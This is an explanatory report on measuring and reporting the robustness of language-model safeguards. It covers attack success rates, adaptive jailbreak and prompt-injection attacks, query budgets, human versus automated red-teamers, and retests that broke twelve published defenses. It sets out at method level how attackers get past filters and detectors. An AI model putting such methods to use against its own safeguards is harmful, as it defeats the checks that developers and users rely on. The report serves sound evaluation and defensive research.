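# Reporting standards for claims that language model safeguards are robust

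## What a robustness figure says and what it leaves out

Companies that release large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, prohibit some uses of them, such as planning a violent attack or writing ransomware. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving prohibited help. The AI company Anthropic uses several for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. It trains the model to refuse, screens requests and replies with smaller AI systems called classifiers, controls who gets access, and monitors usage for signs of misuse. To test safeguards, developers, academic researchers and government testers attack models with permission, which they call red-teaming. They often report the result as a single percentage.

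To interpret a claim like "the safeguard blocked 99% of attacks," a reader needs to know which attacks were tried, whether the attackers had studied the safeguard first, how many attempts each had, and whether they could keep talking to the model after a refusal. The reader also needs to know whether the attackers were people or programs, who decided that an attack had failed, and whether the 99% refers to messages or forbidden topics, and out of how many. For example, the "over 99%" in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is the rate at which a new classifier blocks one specific technique that outside researchers had reported.

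### Refusing a request and withstanding an attack

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines this formally. An attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and transforms it into a different prompt, and the model responds. A judge, which can be a person, program or model, then decides whether the attack succeeded by comparing the response with the original request. The judge does not consider the transformed prompt, because it may hide what the attacker wanted.

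Anthropic calls a jailbreak narrow if it unlocks one specific behavior and universal if it unlocks a whole class. A universal jailbreak usually works on most prohibited requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, but "most" has no agreed threshold, so a tester who reports finding none should also report the cut-off. Reliability also matters. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend, reports that showing a jailbreak works reliably costs more than finding one that works once.

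In many safety tests, the tester sends harmful requests in plain words, without a jailbreak, and counts the refusals. This is worth measuring, but it is a poor guide to how a model behaves under attack. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 200 harmful requests. The models fully complied 3.1% of the time on average when asked once in plain text. When a second model could reword a request after each failure, for up to ten attempts, full compliance rose to about 75%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of the six, went from 2% to 46%.

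The gap can also be small. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models with publicly downloadable weights on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then under known jailbreak techniques. The rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Their attacker was weaker than the one in *MUSE* because it sent only one prompt per trial and could not adjust after a refusal. The two studies also used different models and judges. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. These models may be robust, but Maple and colleagues also suggest that they may fail to understand the transformed prompt, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. A low rate under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for plain requests.

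### The five test conditions

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of prohibited requests, on which an attack obtains the prohibited help. If "99% blocked" refers to attempts, the attack success rate is 1% per attempt. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that this rate is not a property of the model, because a tester can change it without changing the model, by altering the attack procedure, the scoring rule or the assumptions about the attacker. Five test conditions matter most here: the attacker's knowledge of the defense, the query budget, the number of turns allowed, whether the attackers are people or programs, and the grading method.

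Knowledge of the defense matters because an attacker who knows how a safeguard works can aim at its gaps. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack is designed for or adjusted to the particular defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked a defense against prompt injection (instructions that an outsider plants in material the model reads). Their automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defense's design and 95% with full knowledge. Researchers can disclose what the attacker knew in a sentence or two. For example, *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, briefly states that its attacker submits published jailbreak prompts, has no access to the detector and does not adapt to it.

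The query budget is the number of times the attacker may call the target model. Extra calls help some attacks far more than others. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven attacks the same budgets and found that their ranking depended on the budget. Against a small open model, an attack that uses another model to search for good prompts had a 60.5% success rate after five calls, compared with 43.5% for a simpler attack that tries random variations. After a hundred calls, the simpler attack was ahead, 96.0% to 91.5%.

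A turn is one user message and the model's reply within a conversation. Extra turns let an attacker build up context gradually, and they also give the attacker more chances if the tester counts a success at any turn. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) scores only the final turn because counting a success at any of ten turns would make one conversation comparable to ten separate attempts. The effect of extra turns can vary widely between categories of attack. *APort Vault* (2026) examines how often AI agents that handle payments and records make transfers they should not. Allowing several turns raised the number of these transfers from 1 in 2,184 trials to 112 in 2,183 in one category of attack, but made little difference in the others.

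Human attackers and automated search find different weaknesses. On a subset of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human attackers, drawn from a competition with over 500 participants, succeeded 100% of the time. The human figure is for the group as a whole, so it doesn't show how well one person would do. Automated results also depend on which model writes the attacks. When Wang and colleagues changed only that model, the success rate of one multi-turn method on 50 requests rose from 25% to 69%.

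An attack's success rate depends on what the grading method counts as success. In *MUSE*, one multi-turn method obtained full compliance on 28.5% of the 200 requests, but the figure is 72.6% if partial answers with usable content also count. Neither threshold is wrong, but reporting only one figure would give readers quite a different picture of the safeguards from reporting only the other. The judge's mistakes can also affect either figure.

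### Success per attempt and success per request

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that "attack success rate" usually means the proportion of prohibited requests on which the attacker got what they wanted, although the name suggests a proportion of attacks. Reports often mention only in the fine details whether that took one attempt or any of several hundred, and sometimes they omit it.

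The arithmetic shows how much hangs on this. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
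| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If *p* is 1%, a developer could truthfully report that the safeguard blocked 99% of attempts, and a critic could truthfully report that an attacker with a hundred attempts gets through the same safeguard 63% of the time.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a simplification. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts, and if some requests almost never succeed while others often do, the total across requests will be lower than predicted. A developer who notices the attempts and suspends the account may also stop the attacker long before the hundredth try, which is one reason to report how a test handled account monitoring.

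Published comparisons do have this problem. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined one by Huang and colleagues, in which a new attack scored 89% against Meta's Llama 2 model and an established rival scored 31%. The new attack drew 392 replies per request and in effect counted a success if any of them was harmful, while the rival drew only one. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times with the randomness of the model's replies turned up. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study that also counted any success in about 50 tries reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods. The judges differed, and many of the 160 requests were not clearly prohibited.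 Still, repeated attempts alone accounted for most of the best method's apparent success.

A similar gap appears when an attack has adjustable settings and the tester reports only the best setting's result. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the best single setting's success rate was 18 to 33 percentage points lower than the share of requests on which at least one tested setting succeeded.

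Developers' own documents can leave the unit unclear. Kaur's example is the system card (the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards) for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic's testers sent 328 prompts, and for four of them (1.2%) the model gave a reply that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. But they sampled five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful replies. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of replies that were harmful, which is closer to what users would encounter.

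### What zero successes prove

When *n* independent trials produce no successful attack, the true success rate could still be above zero. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval for that rate is close to 3/*n*, found by setting the chance of *n* straight failures, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 5% and solving for *p*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples larger than 30. Zero successes in 300 trials are therefore consistent with a rate as high as 1%, the same rate as in "99% blocked". Zero in 520 trials, the size of a widely used set of harmful requests, are consistent with a rate as high as 0.57%.

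A clean result is still useful evidence, and Kaur argues against people who think it is worthless. If the true failure rate were 1%, 520 trials would produce no failures only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. If the true rate were one in a thousand, they would produce no failures 59% of the time. Tests of ordinary size can rule out common failures but provide very little evidence about rare ones, which are what people worry about when the failure is help with a mass-casualty weapon.

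The rule also depends on what counts as a trial. Test prompts often come in families that share a template, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. By the standard correction, 520 prompts in families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information as 274 independent prompts. Human red-teaming reduces the count much further, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, each shaped by the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. If three experts each do this and all fail, they have run three trials. The rule breaks down with so few trials, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 63%.

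All of this holds only for attacks like the ones the testers tried. A new jailbreak could work often even if 300 attempts with old, published ones failed, since the developer may have trained the model against the old ones. The attackers may also not have been very good. Kaur recommends running the same procedure, as a control, on a model known to be capable of the harmful output and reporting how often it succeeds there. If it fails there as well, the zero is not evidence that the safeguards are robust. According to Kaur, developers routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the rate.

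Testers could easily supply most of the other missing details, because they already have them. But in a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Three questions remain to be examined case by case: what have researchers and governments proposed that testers should disclose, who actually discloses it, and how much would the published figures change with a different attacker, a larger budget or another judge?

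## Twelve published defenses retested by stronger attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and thirteen colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, published retests of twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defenses were near zero. Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve, with success rates above 90% against most of them. USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, later included the paper in its 2026 program.

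Nasr and colleagues criticize the usual ways of testing defenses, which are to replay a fixed set of published attack prompts or to run a general-purpose automated attack with little computing power and no adjustment to the defense. They call instead for an adaptive attacker, one who changes strategy to suit the design of the defense and has no artificial limit on computing power. Cryptographers have assumed that the enemy knows how the system works since Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote about it in 1883. Researchers who tried to protect image classifiers had to relearn this, and wrote checklists about it in 2019 and 2020.

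Because Nasr and colleagues put no limit on the attack budget, they tested only whether each defense can be broken, not how hard it is to break. They don't count a defense as secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day.

### The defenses and their first figures

Three of the twelve defenses change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, such as an incoming email, so the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) adds a computer-generated string that makes refusals more likely. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate classifiers that flag suspicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON check the model's behavior and depend on the attacker not knowing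 how.

The retest used jailbreaks against only two defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, with harmful requests from a set called HarmBench. It used prompt injections against the other ten, so most of the evidence is about outsiders trying to hijack someone else's model rather than users seeking prohibited help. The two jailbreak defenses did no better than the rest, though. The attacks succeeded on 98% of requests against RPO and on all of them against Circuit Breakers.

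For four defenses, the inventors' figures can be set beside the retest:

| Defense | First reported | Retest | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Attack succeeded on under 2% of documents | 99% of tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 47% with GPT-5 Mini | Newer models, harder tasks, probably a weaker version |
| RPO | 6% of requests with GPT-4, 0% with Llama 2 | 98% and 96% of requests, with two different attacks | Different set of requests |
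| MetaSecAlign | 2% of tasks | 96% of tasks | Same benchmark, but only part of it |
| Data Sentinel | Almost no attacks missed | Bypassed in every case | Same benchmark; attacker also had to make the model do another task |

The last column matters because a different attacker does not explain the whole gap. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested their method on GPT-4 and two older models, using 1,000 synthetic documents. All of the attacks were variations on a simple instruction to reply with one keyword. The simplest of the three versions of Spotlighting, which puts markers around the untrusted text, cut the success rate only by about half, and they recommended against it. The figure below 2% belongs to the stronger versions. Nasr and colleagues describe Spotlighting as a method that uses delimiters, so they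 probably retested the version that Hines and colleagues had recommended against. The original claim still lacks good support, since even the stronger versions were tested only on a keyword attack, but the 2% and 99% figures are not directly comparable.

A Google study, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), gives some reason to doubt the stronger versions too. It examined a variant that inserts markers throughout an email and concluded that the markers work mainly by breaking up the text of an injection, which makes the model less likely to recognize it as an instruction. It also notes that such a defense would probably work less well in some languages.

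A paper's claim that its defense resists "adaptive" attacks guarantees little. In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (RPO), Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) aimed to resist an attacker who could switch between jailbreaks until one worked. They used a simulated attacker to develop the defense and described the result as resistant to adaptive attacks. But the simulated attacker chose from a set of existing jailbreaks, and an attacker who could learn from the defended model's replies succeeded almost every time.

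### What a fixed test could not detect

Nasr and colleagues also compared two attacks on the same models and tasks. They used 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles things like email and travel bookings while an attacker plants instructions in what it reads. One attack was the benchmark's own fixed attack, and the other was an automated search that could make up to 800 queries per task and see how the system responded. The percentages below are the shares of tasks on which each attack succeeded.

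| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
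| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack failed every time against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. Someone who added any of these seven defenses to the model and ran the standard test could therefore truthfully report an attack success rate of 0%, although the defense did not contribute to that result.

Some of the defenses also helped a little against adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defenses add no robustness over the undefended model, which fits the Gemini results. But Spotlighting cut the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a large gap even for 80 tasks. The search's results vary a lot from run to run, and each task got only one run, so it would take repeated runs to settle whether Spotlighting helps. PIGuard was the most resistant defense on Gemini, but the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without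 a defense.

The search mostly did not need a large query budget. When it succeeded, it typically took 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defense and the model, and it rarely improved much after 200.

The sample of defenses is also limited, because Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, such as CaMeL. Planted text cannot change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have failed by construction in most of the chosen tasks. The researchers point out that such designs suit only some kinds of work and make agents noticeably less useful. Still, the twelve defenses that failed did not include the kind most likely to survive.

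### Programs against people

The researchers used three automated attackers. They ran the search described above against the defenses on AgentDojo. They used the second, a model trained by reinforcement learning, on RPO, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each request. The third needs access to the model's internals, and they used it only on RPO. For each defense, they picked the attacker they thought most likely to succeed, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

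The human attackers came from an online competition with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, spread over ten models and five defenses. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text but did not know whether a defense was in place. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

People succeeded on all 29 scenarios that both they and the search program attempted, while the program succeeded on 69%. A scenario counted as a success for people if any one of up to several hundred participants succeeded, whereas the program had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The competition is therefore good evidence that a crowd beats one run of this search, but weak evidence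 that a skilled individual does.

The competition results look very different when counted per submission. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its extended reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. Without that mode, the figure against MELON rounds to 0.0%, even though participants beat every scenario at least once. MELON could therefore be described as blocking nearly every submission or as failing against persistent attackers. Compared with no defense, Spotlighting's success rate per submission rose for four of six models, from 28.8% to 43.7% in one case. Spotlighting probably didn't make the models weaker, since participants with different skills chose which challenges to work on, and the prizes rewarded repeated submissions of ever shorter attacks.

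### The 2024 study of human attackers

A year earlier, human attackers had already shown that automated tests could overstate how robust a defense was. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) noted in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that several new defenses had nearly perfect scores against automated attacks that sent a single message. Because real users can send more than one, the researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, gave experienced red-teamers a chat window and 240 harmful requests from HarmBench.

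The red-teamers attacked four defenses applied to a small Llama 3 model, and each had 30 minutes per request. If the first person only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. An attempt counted as a success only if the red-teamer, a human reviewer and then GPT-4o all judged it successful. For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated attacks and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded. Two of these attacks had access to the model's internals, which the red-teamers did not.

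On the three defenses with public code, people succeeded on 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points more of the requests than all six programs combined. No automated attack had succeeded against the fourth, a commercial system called Cygnet, in its developers' paper, but people broke it on 70.4% of requests. Successful human attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. Automated scores also ranked the defenses incorrectly, since Cygnet did better than a defense called RR against programs but worse against people. RR is the method behind Circuit Breakers, which Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker later broke on every request.

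Li and colleagues urge caution about the comparison, particularly for Cygnet, where they relied on its developers' automated attack results. A bigger problem is that the human attackers could use many turns, while none of the six programs could hold a conversation. About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench used more than one turn, but no human attacker was restricted to a single message, so the study cannot separate the effect of using people from the effect of allowing more turns.

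Later work suggests that much of the gap came from the extra chances to adapt, which programs can now use too. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which language models attack other language models. Attackers succeeded 0 to 1% of the time when only their first message counted, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds, in which they could see earlier replies and change their approach. The targets included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were far stronger than the models of 2024. The defending model had no memory of previous rounds, so the benchmark measures repeated attempts by an attacker that learns, not gradual persuasion over a long conversation.

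Using more kinds of attacker still helps. Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks by pooling three attacking models as with the best one alone. The gap between people and programs has narrowed since 2024 if one compares the best participant's 75% with the search's 69%, but these are tests of prompt injection on different models. None of these studies repeated the 2024 design with a modern automated attacker, which would test this directly.

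### The advice to people who build defenses

Nasr and colleagues draw four lessons for defense developers. Small fixed test sets are misleading, and the defenses that report near-zero attack success rates on them are often among the easiest to break. Automated adaptive attacks are worth running, but withstanding them is only a minimum requirement, and developers should not tune a defense to beat those particular attacks. Human red-teamers still find attacks that automated methods miss. Automated judges can be fooled, so their verdicts need checking.

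Some of the advice is easy to follow. Academic authors should attack their own defense by hand, since they know best where it is weak, and should release code that makes it easy for others to attack it too. Companies should give their human red-teamers full details of every defense in the system. Evidence that a defense is robust should come from serious attempts to break it that failed.

The recommendations leave the attacker's budget unrestricted, so they don't specify how many queries, hours or people would make a failed attack convincing. A critic can always reply that the authors should have tried harder. An unrestricted budget makes sense for showing that a defense is broken, but it doesn't help an honest author who wants to claim that one holds. In practice, such an author can only report which attacks were tried, what the attackers knew and what resources they used. Two papers from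 2026 show how this works.

### JBShield, and a defense whose authors attacked it

JBShield detects jailbreaks by reading a model's internal activity, and a second component steers the model toward safe behavior. Its developers reported testing it against attacks adapted to the detector, with a 0% attack success rate in some settings. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, could not repeat that test because the developers had not described the adapted attack in detail and had published no code. Derya and Sunar therefore designed their own attack, with full access to both the model and the detector.

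On a small Llama 3 model, the attack succeeded up to 53.4% of the time against the detector alone and up to 30.7% with the steering component switched on. Recalibrating the detector did not fix the problem, as the attack's success rate against it ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% across five recalibrations.

These percentages need a correction. Derya and Sunar started with 100 harmful requests, but in the strongest setting their attack produced a candidate prompt for only 88 of them, and they divided by 88. The attack succeeded on 47 of the original 100 requests, or 47%. The conclusion is the same, but 47% is the better figure for comparing this study with others.

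The paper also has one of the clearest measurements of how much an attack gains from knowledge of the defense. An earlier version of the attack, which targeted only the model's tendency to refuse and ignored the detector, succeeded 6.1% of the time in the corresponding setting. Accounting for the detector raised this to 53.4%. A researcher who had stopped after the first attack could have published a very favorable figure for JBShield.

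Derya and Sunar then proposed a replacement and held it to the same standard. The new detector caught every prompt from the attack that had beaten JBShield. When they attacked it with complete knowledge of its design, the best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many steps. Reporting the steps alongside the success rate is good practice, and it partly shows how hard they tried to break the detector. But the 7% is not a worst case. It comes from tests by the people who built the defense, on one model and with one family of attacks. The new detector also caught only 58% of prompts from an existing automated attack that writes natural-sounding text, while JBShield caught 77%.

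### A stack of seven safeguards

Companies usually combine several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards, separately and together, on two older open models. They say that all their results come from an attacker who knows the defense, except for one defense that they could not test this way within their budget, and that they report this exception. They include rates for unmodified requests and a fixed attack as baselines.

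This disclosure matters because results depend heavily on the attacker. One filter blocked every prompt from a fixed attack but none of the 100 prompts from an attacker who knew about the filter. Under the main adaptive attack on the weaker of the two models, 74% of attempts succeeded with no safeguard, and five of the seven safeguards made no detectable difference. A sixth, which runs the model on several altered copies of a request and follows the majority of the replies, lowered the rate to 65%. The seventh, a guard model (a classifier that screens requests and replies), lowered it to 3%.

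Against a second kind of attacker that also knew the defense, the guard model let through 19%, six times as much as against the first. The second attacker evaluated a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first. Saying that an attacker knew the defense is therefore not a full description of a test.

Measuring safeguards separately also made the combination look stronger than it was. Judging by their individual results, the six safeguards other than the guard model should together have let through 47% of attempts. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six together, 57% of attempts succeeded. With the guard model added, the stack let through 2%, about the same as the guard model alone, and refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts.

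On the other model, which refuses more readily, no attack on the full stack succeeded in 300 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed report this as no successful attack found within the stated budget, rather than as a measured success rate of zero. Even 300 independent failures would be consistent with a success rate of 1%, and these attempts weren't independent, because they were three runs on the same 100 requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed don't present their findings as corrections to the inventors' results, because their tests are harder than the inventors' own.

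### How much should the attacker know?

A company could reasonably object that these attackers are unrealistic. The search program could see the confidence scores of the filters it was attacking, and the reinforcement learning attacker received the methods section of each paper. Ordinary customers can't see a filter's scores or its design. Many people who try a jailbreak will copy one and give up when it fails, and somebody who sends 800 suspicious messages may lose their account. Nasr and colleagues say that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks, and the 0.4% success rate per submission against MELON suggests that casual attackers would mostly fail.

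The usual argument against relying on secrecy is that secrets get out and that attackers can learn about a defense by probing it. Most of these twelve defenses were not secret, because their inventors had published them. Hines and colleagues conceded in their original paper that an attacker who learned the system prompt could easily defeat the delimiter version of Spotlighting. Model Armor, whose design is proprietary, did about as well on Gemini as filters anyone can download. The competition participants beat every scenario without knowing which defenses they faced.

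How much secrecy helps depends on the defense. Knowing the design raised the attack success rate by 19 percentage points against MELON and by about 47 against JBShield. An attacker who ignored JBShield succeeded only 6.1% of the time, but did not try to find out what was blocking the prompts, so that figure is a poor estimate of what a patient outsider would achieve.

The objection is strongest for harms that come from large numbers of casual users, where the average attacker matters most. It is much weaker where a single success could be disastrous, such as help with a biological weapon, because the main concern there is the determined attacker. It also weakens if one expert can find a universal jailbreak and post it online, since everyone else can then use it without the expert's knowledge. Developers should test attackers both with and without full knowledge of the defense and publish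 both figures, as Nasr and colleagues did for MELON. A developer who can run only one test should give the attacker full knowledge, because the other figure stops being valid once the design leaks.

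## The number of attempts allowed

Nasr and colleagues did not limit their attackers' budget because they wanted to learn whether each defense could fail at all. A developer who publishes an attack success rate has to stop testing at some point, and the choice of that point can change the rate a great deal.

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argued in a position paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, that many published comparisons ignore this. A test's success rate is an estimate of an underlying quantity, such as the chance that a certain kind of attacker gets a certain kind of help. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying quantities are comparable and each test measures its own accurately. They give the example of a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three. These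 results don't show that the new drug is better, and a larger trial wouldn't fix the mismatch.

One comparison of attacks on Llama 2 was flawed because it gave one attack 392 tries per request and its rival only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The rival's search had produced 500 candidate prompts per request, but the test used only the last. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would count a success if any of 392 of those candidates worked. They also want anyone who counts the best of many tries to show that the attack beats repeating the plain request the same number of times.

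These mistakes are hard to spot because researchers use the same term for different measures. Some use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one of several prompts works, and others use it for the success rate of the single best prompt across all requests. If one prompt works on half of the requests and a second prompt works on the other half, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%. Many papers don't specify which definition they use, and their published code often omits the calculation. Readers can rarely correct the figure themselves, because they would need a record of every reply.

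### Two safeguards that both fail on 1% of attempts

Disclosing the number of attempts does not show how a safeguard's failures are spread across requests. Suppose two safeguards each fail on 1% of attempts. With the first, every request has a 1% chance of getting through on each attempt, so an attacker who tries each request 100 times will succeed with about 63% of them. With the second, 1% of requests always get through and the rest never do, so the attacker succeeds with 1% of requests regardless of the number of attempts. The table adds a case in between.

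| Safeguard | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request breaks 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| One request in 10 breaks 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One request in 100 always breaks, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* describes only the first row. If attempts are independent and succeed at an average rate of *p*, it gives the highest possible share of requests that would break within *k* attempts, and the lowest possible share is *p*. If a developer reports only that 99% of attempts failed, readers therefore know just that between 1% and 63% of requests would break within 100 attempts.

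The safeguards also need different repairs. The developer of the safeguard in the last row can examine the few requests that always break it and fix those failures. The safeguard in the first row has no such set of requests to fix, and a persistent attacker will eventually get any request past it.

Real models fall between these extremes. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings for how the model picks its words, and collected 49 replies per request under each. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests that broke at least once in 49 replies climbed as the settings became more random. The requests differed in how easily they broke. If each had broken 20% of the time, 49 replies would have broken practically all of them under every setting. Extra randomness made success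 less likely on many requests but gave others that had almost never broken a small chance of breaking, which adds up over 49 replies.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest public example of repeated attempts. The attack sends random variations of the same prompt until one works. With 10,000 variations, it succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o and 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used the data from that attack, which cover 159 HarmBench requests, to work out why success rises as it does with more attempts.

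For any single request, they found that each extra attempt multiplies the chance that every attempt fails by the same factor, as the simple formula predicts. Across all requests, the attacker's progress is much slower, because the easy requests break early and leave those that almost never break. At high success rates, the share of requests still unbroken after *k* attempts is roughly proportional to *k*^(−*b*), where *b* is a constant for a given model and type of attack. If *b* is 0.4, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share by 60%, and the next 60% cut takes another tenfold increase.

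Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this pattern appears only when enough requests have success rates close to zero, and that the number of such requests determines *b*. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was the exception, and its results are consistent with the proof. The attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so there weren't enough requests with success rates near zero to slow it down, and its overall success rate rose faster than the pattern predicts.

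### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Measuring success at 1,000 attempts on 159 requests takes 159,000 attempts, and most testers won't pay for that. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a way to estimate the result from a smaller test. They assume that the success rates of individual requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. The tester makes a modest number of attempts on each request, counts the successes and finds the parameters that fit best. For a large number of attempts *N*, the attack success rate is then approximately

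1 − [Γ(*α* + *β*)/Γ(*β*)] × *N*^(−*α*),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The version that usually predicted best starts from a measured result. If the attack has broken a share *S* of requests after *n* attempts each, the prediction for *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *S*) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*.

Turning this around gives Budget@τ, the predicted number of attempts an attacker needs to break a chosen share *τ* of requests:

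*n* × [(1 − *S*)/(1 − *τ*)]^(1/*α*).

Suppose two models both lose 50% of requests after 100 attempts, with *α* at 0.4 for one and 0.8 for the other. After 1,000 attempts the predictions are 80% and 92%. Breaking 90% of requests takes about 5,600 attempts on the first model and about 750 on the second. The two models look identical at 100 attempts, which is the best argument for reporting Budget@τ. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small *α* means risk grows quickly with more attempts, but their formula implies the opposite.)

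They tested the method on all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts on each of the 159 requests to establish the true success rates, then used 100 attempts to predict success at 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. For comparison, they put each request's own success rate over 100 attempts into the simple formula, which gave an error of 12.04 points. This approach underestimates success because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

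Uneven success across requests also reversed the ranking of two attacks in these tests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, the fitted curves imply that an attack that writes suffixes succeeds on about 27% of single attempts, compared with about 15% for random variations. By the fifteenth attempt, random variations were ahead, and at 1,000 attempts the actual figures were 75% for the suffix attack and 93% for random variations. The suffix attack had more requests on which it almost never worked.

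Predictions of Budget@τ were rougher. Feng and colleagues report three for a 95% target, each based on 200 attempts per request. They predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. The third is barely a prediction, since the true number was only slightly above the 200 attempts already made. Feng and colleagues have released the method as a free Python package called *SABER*.

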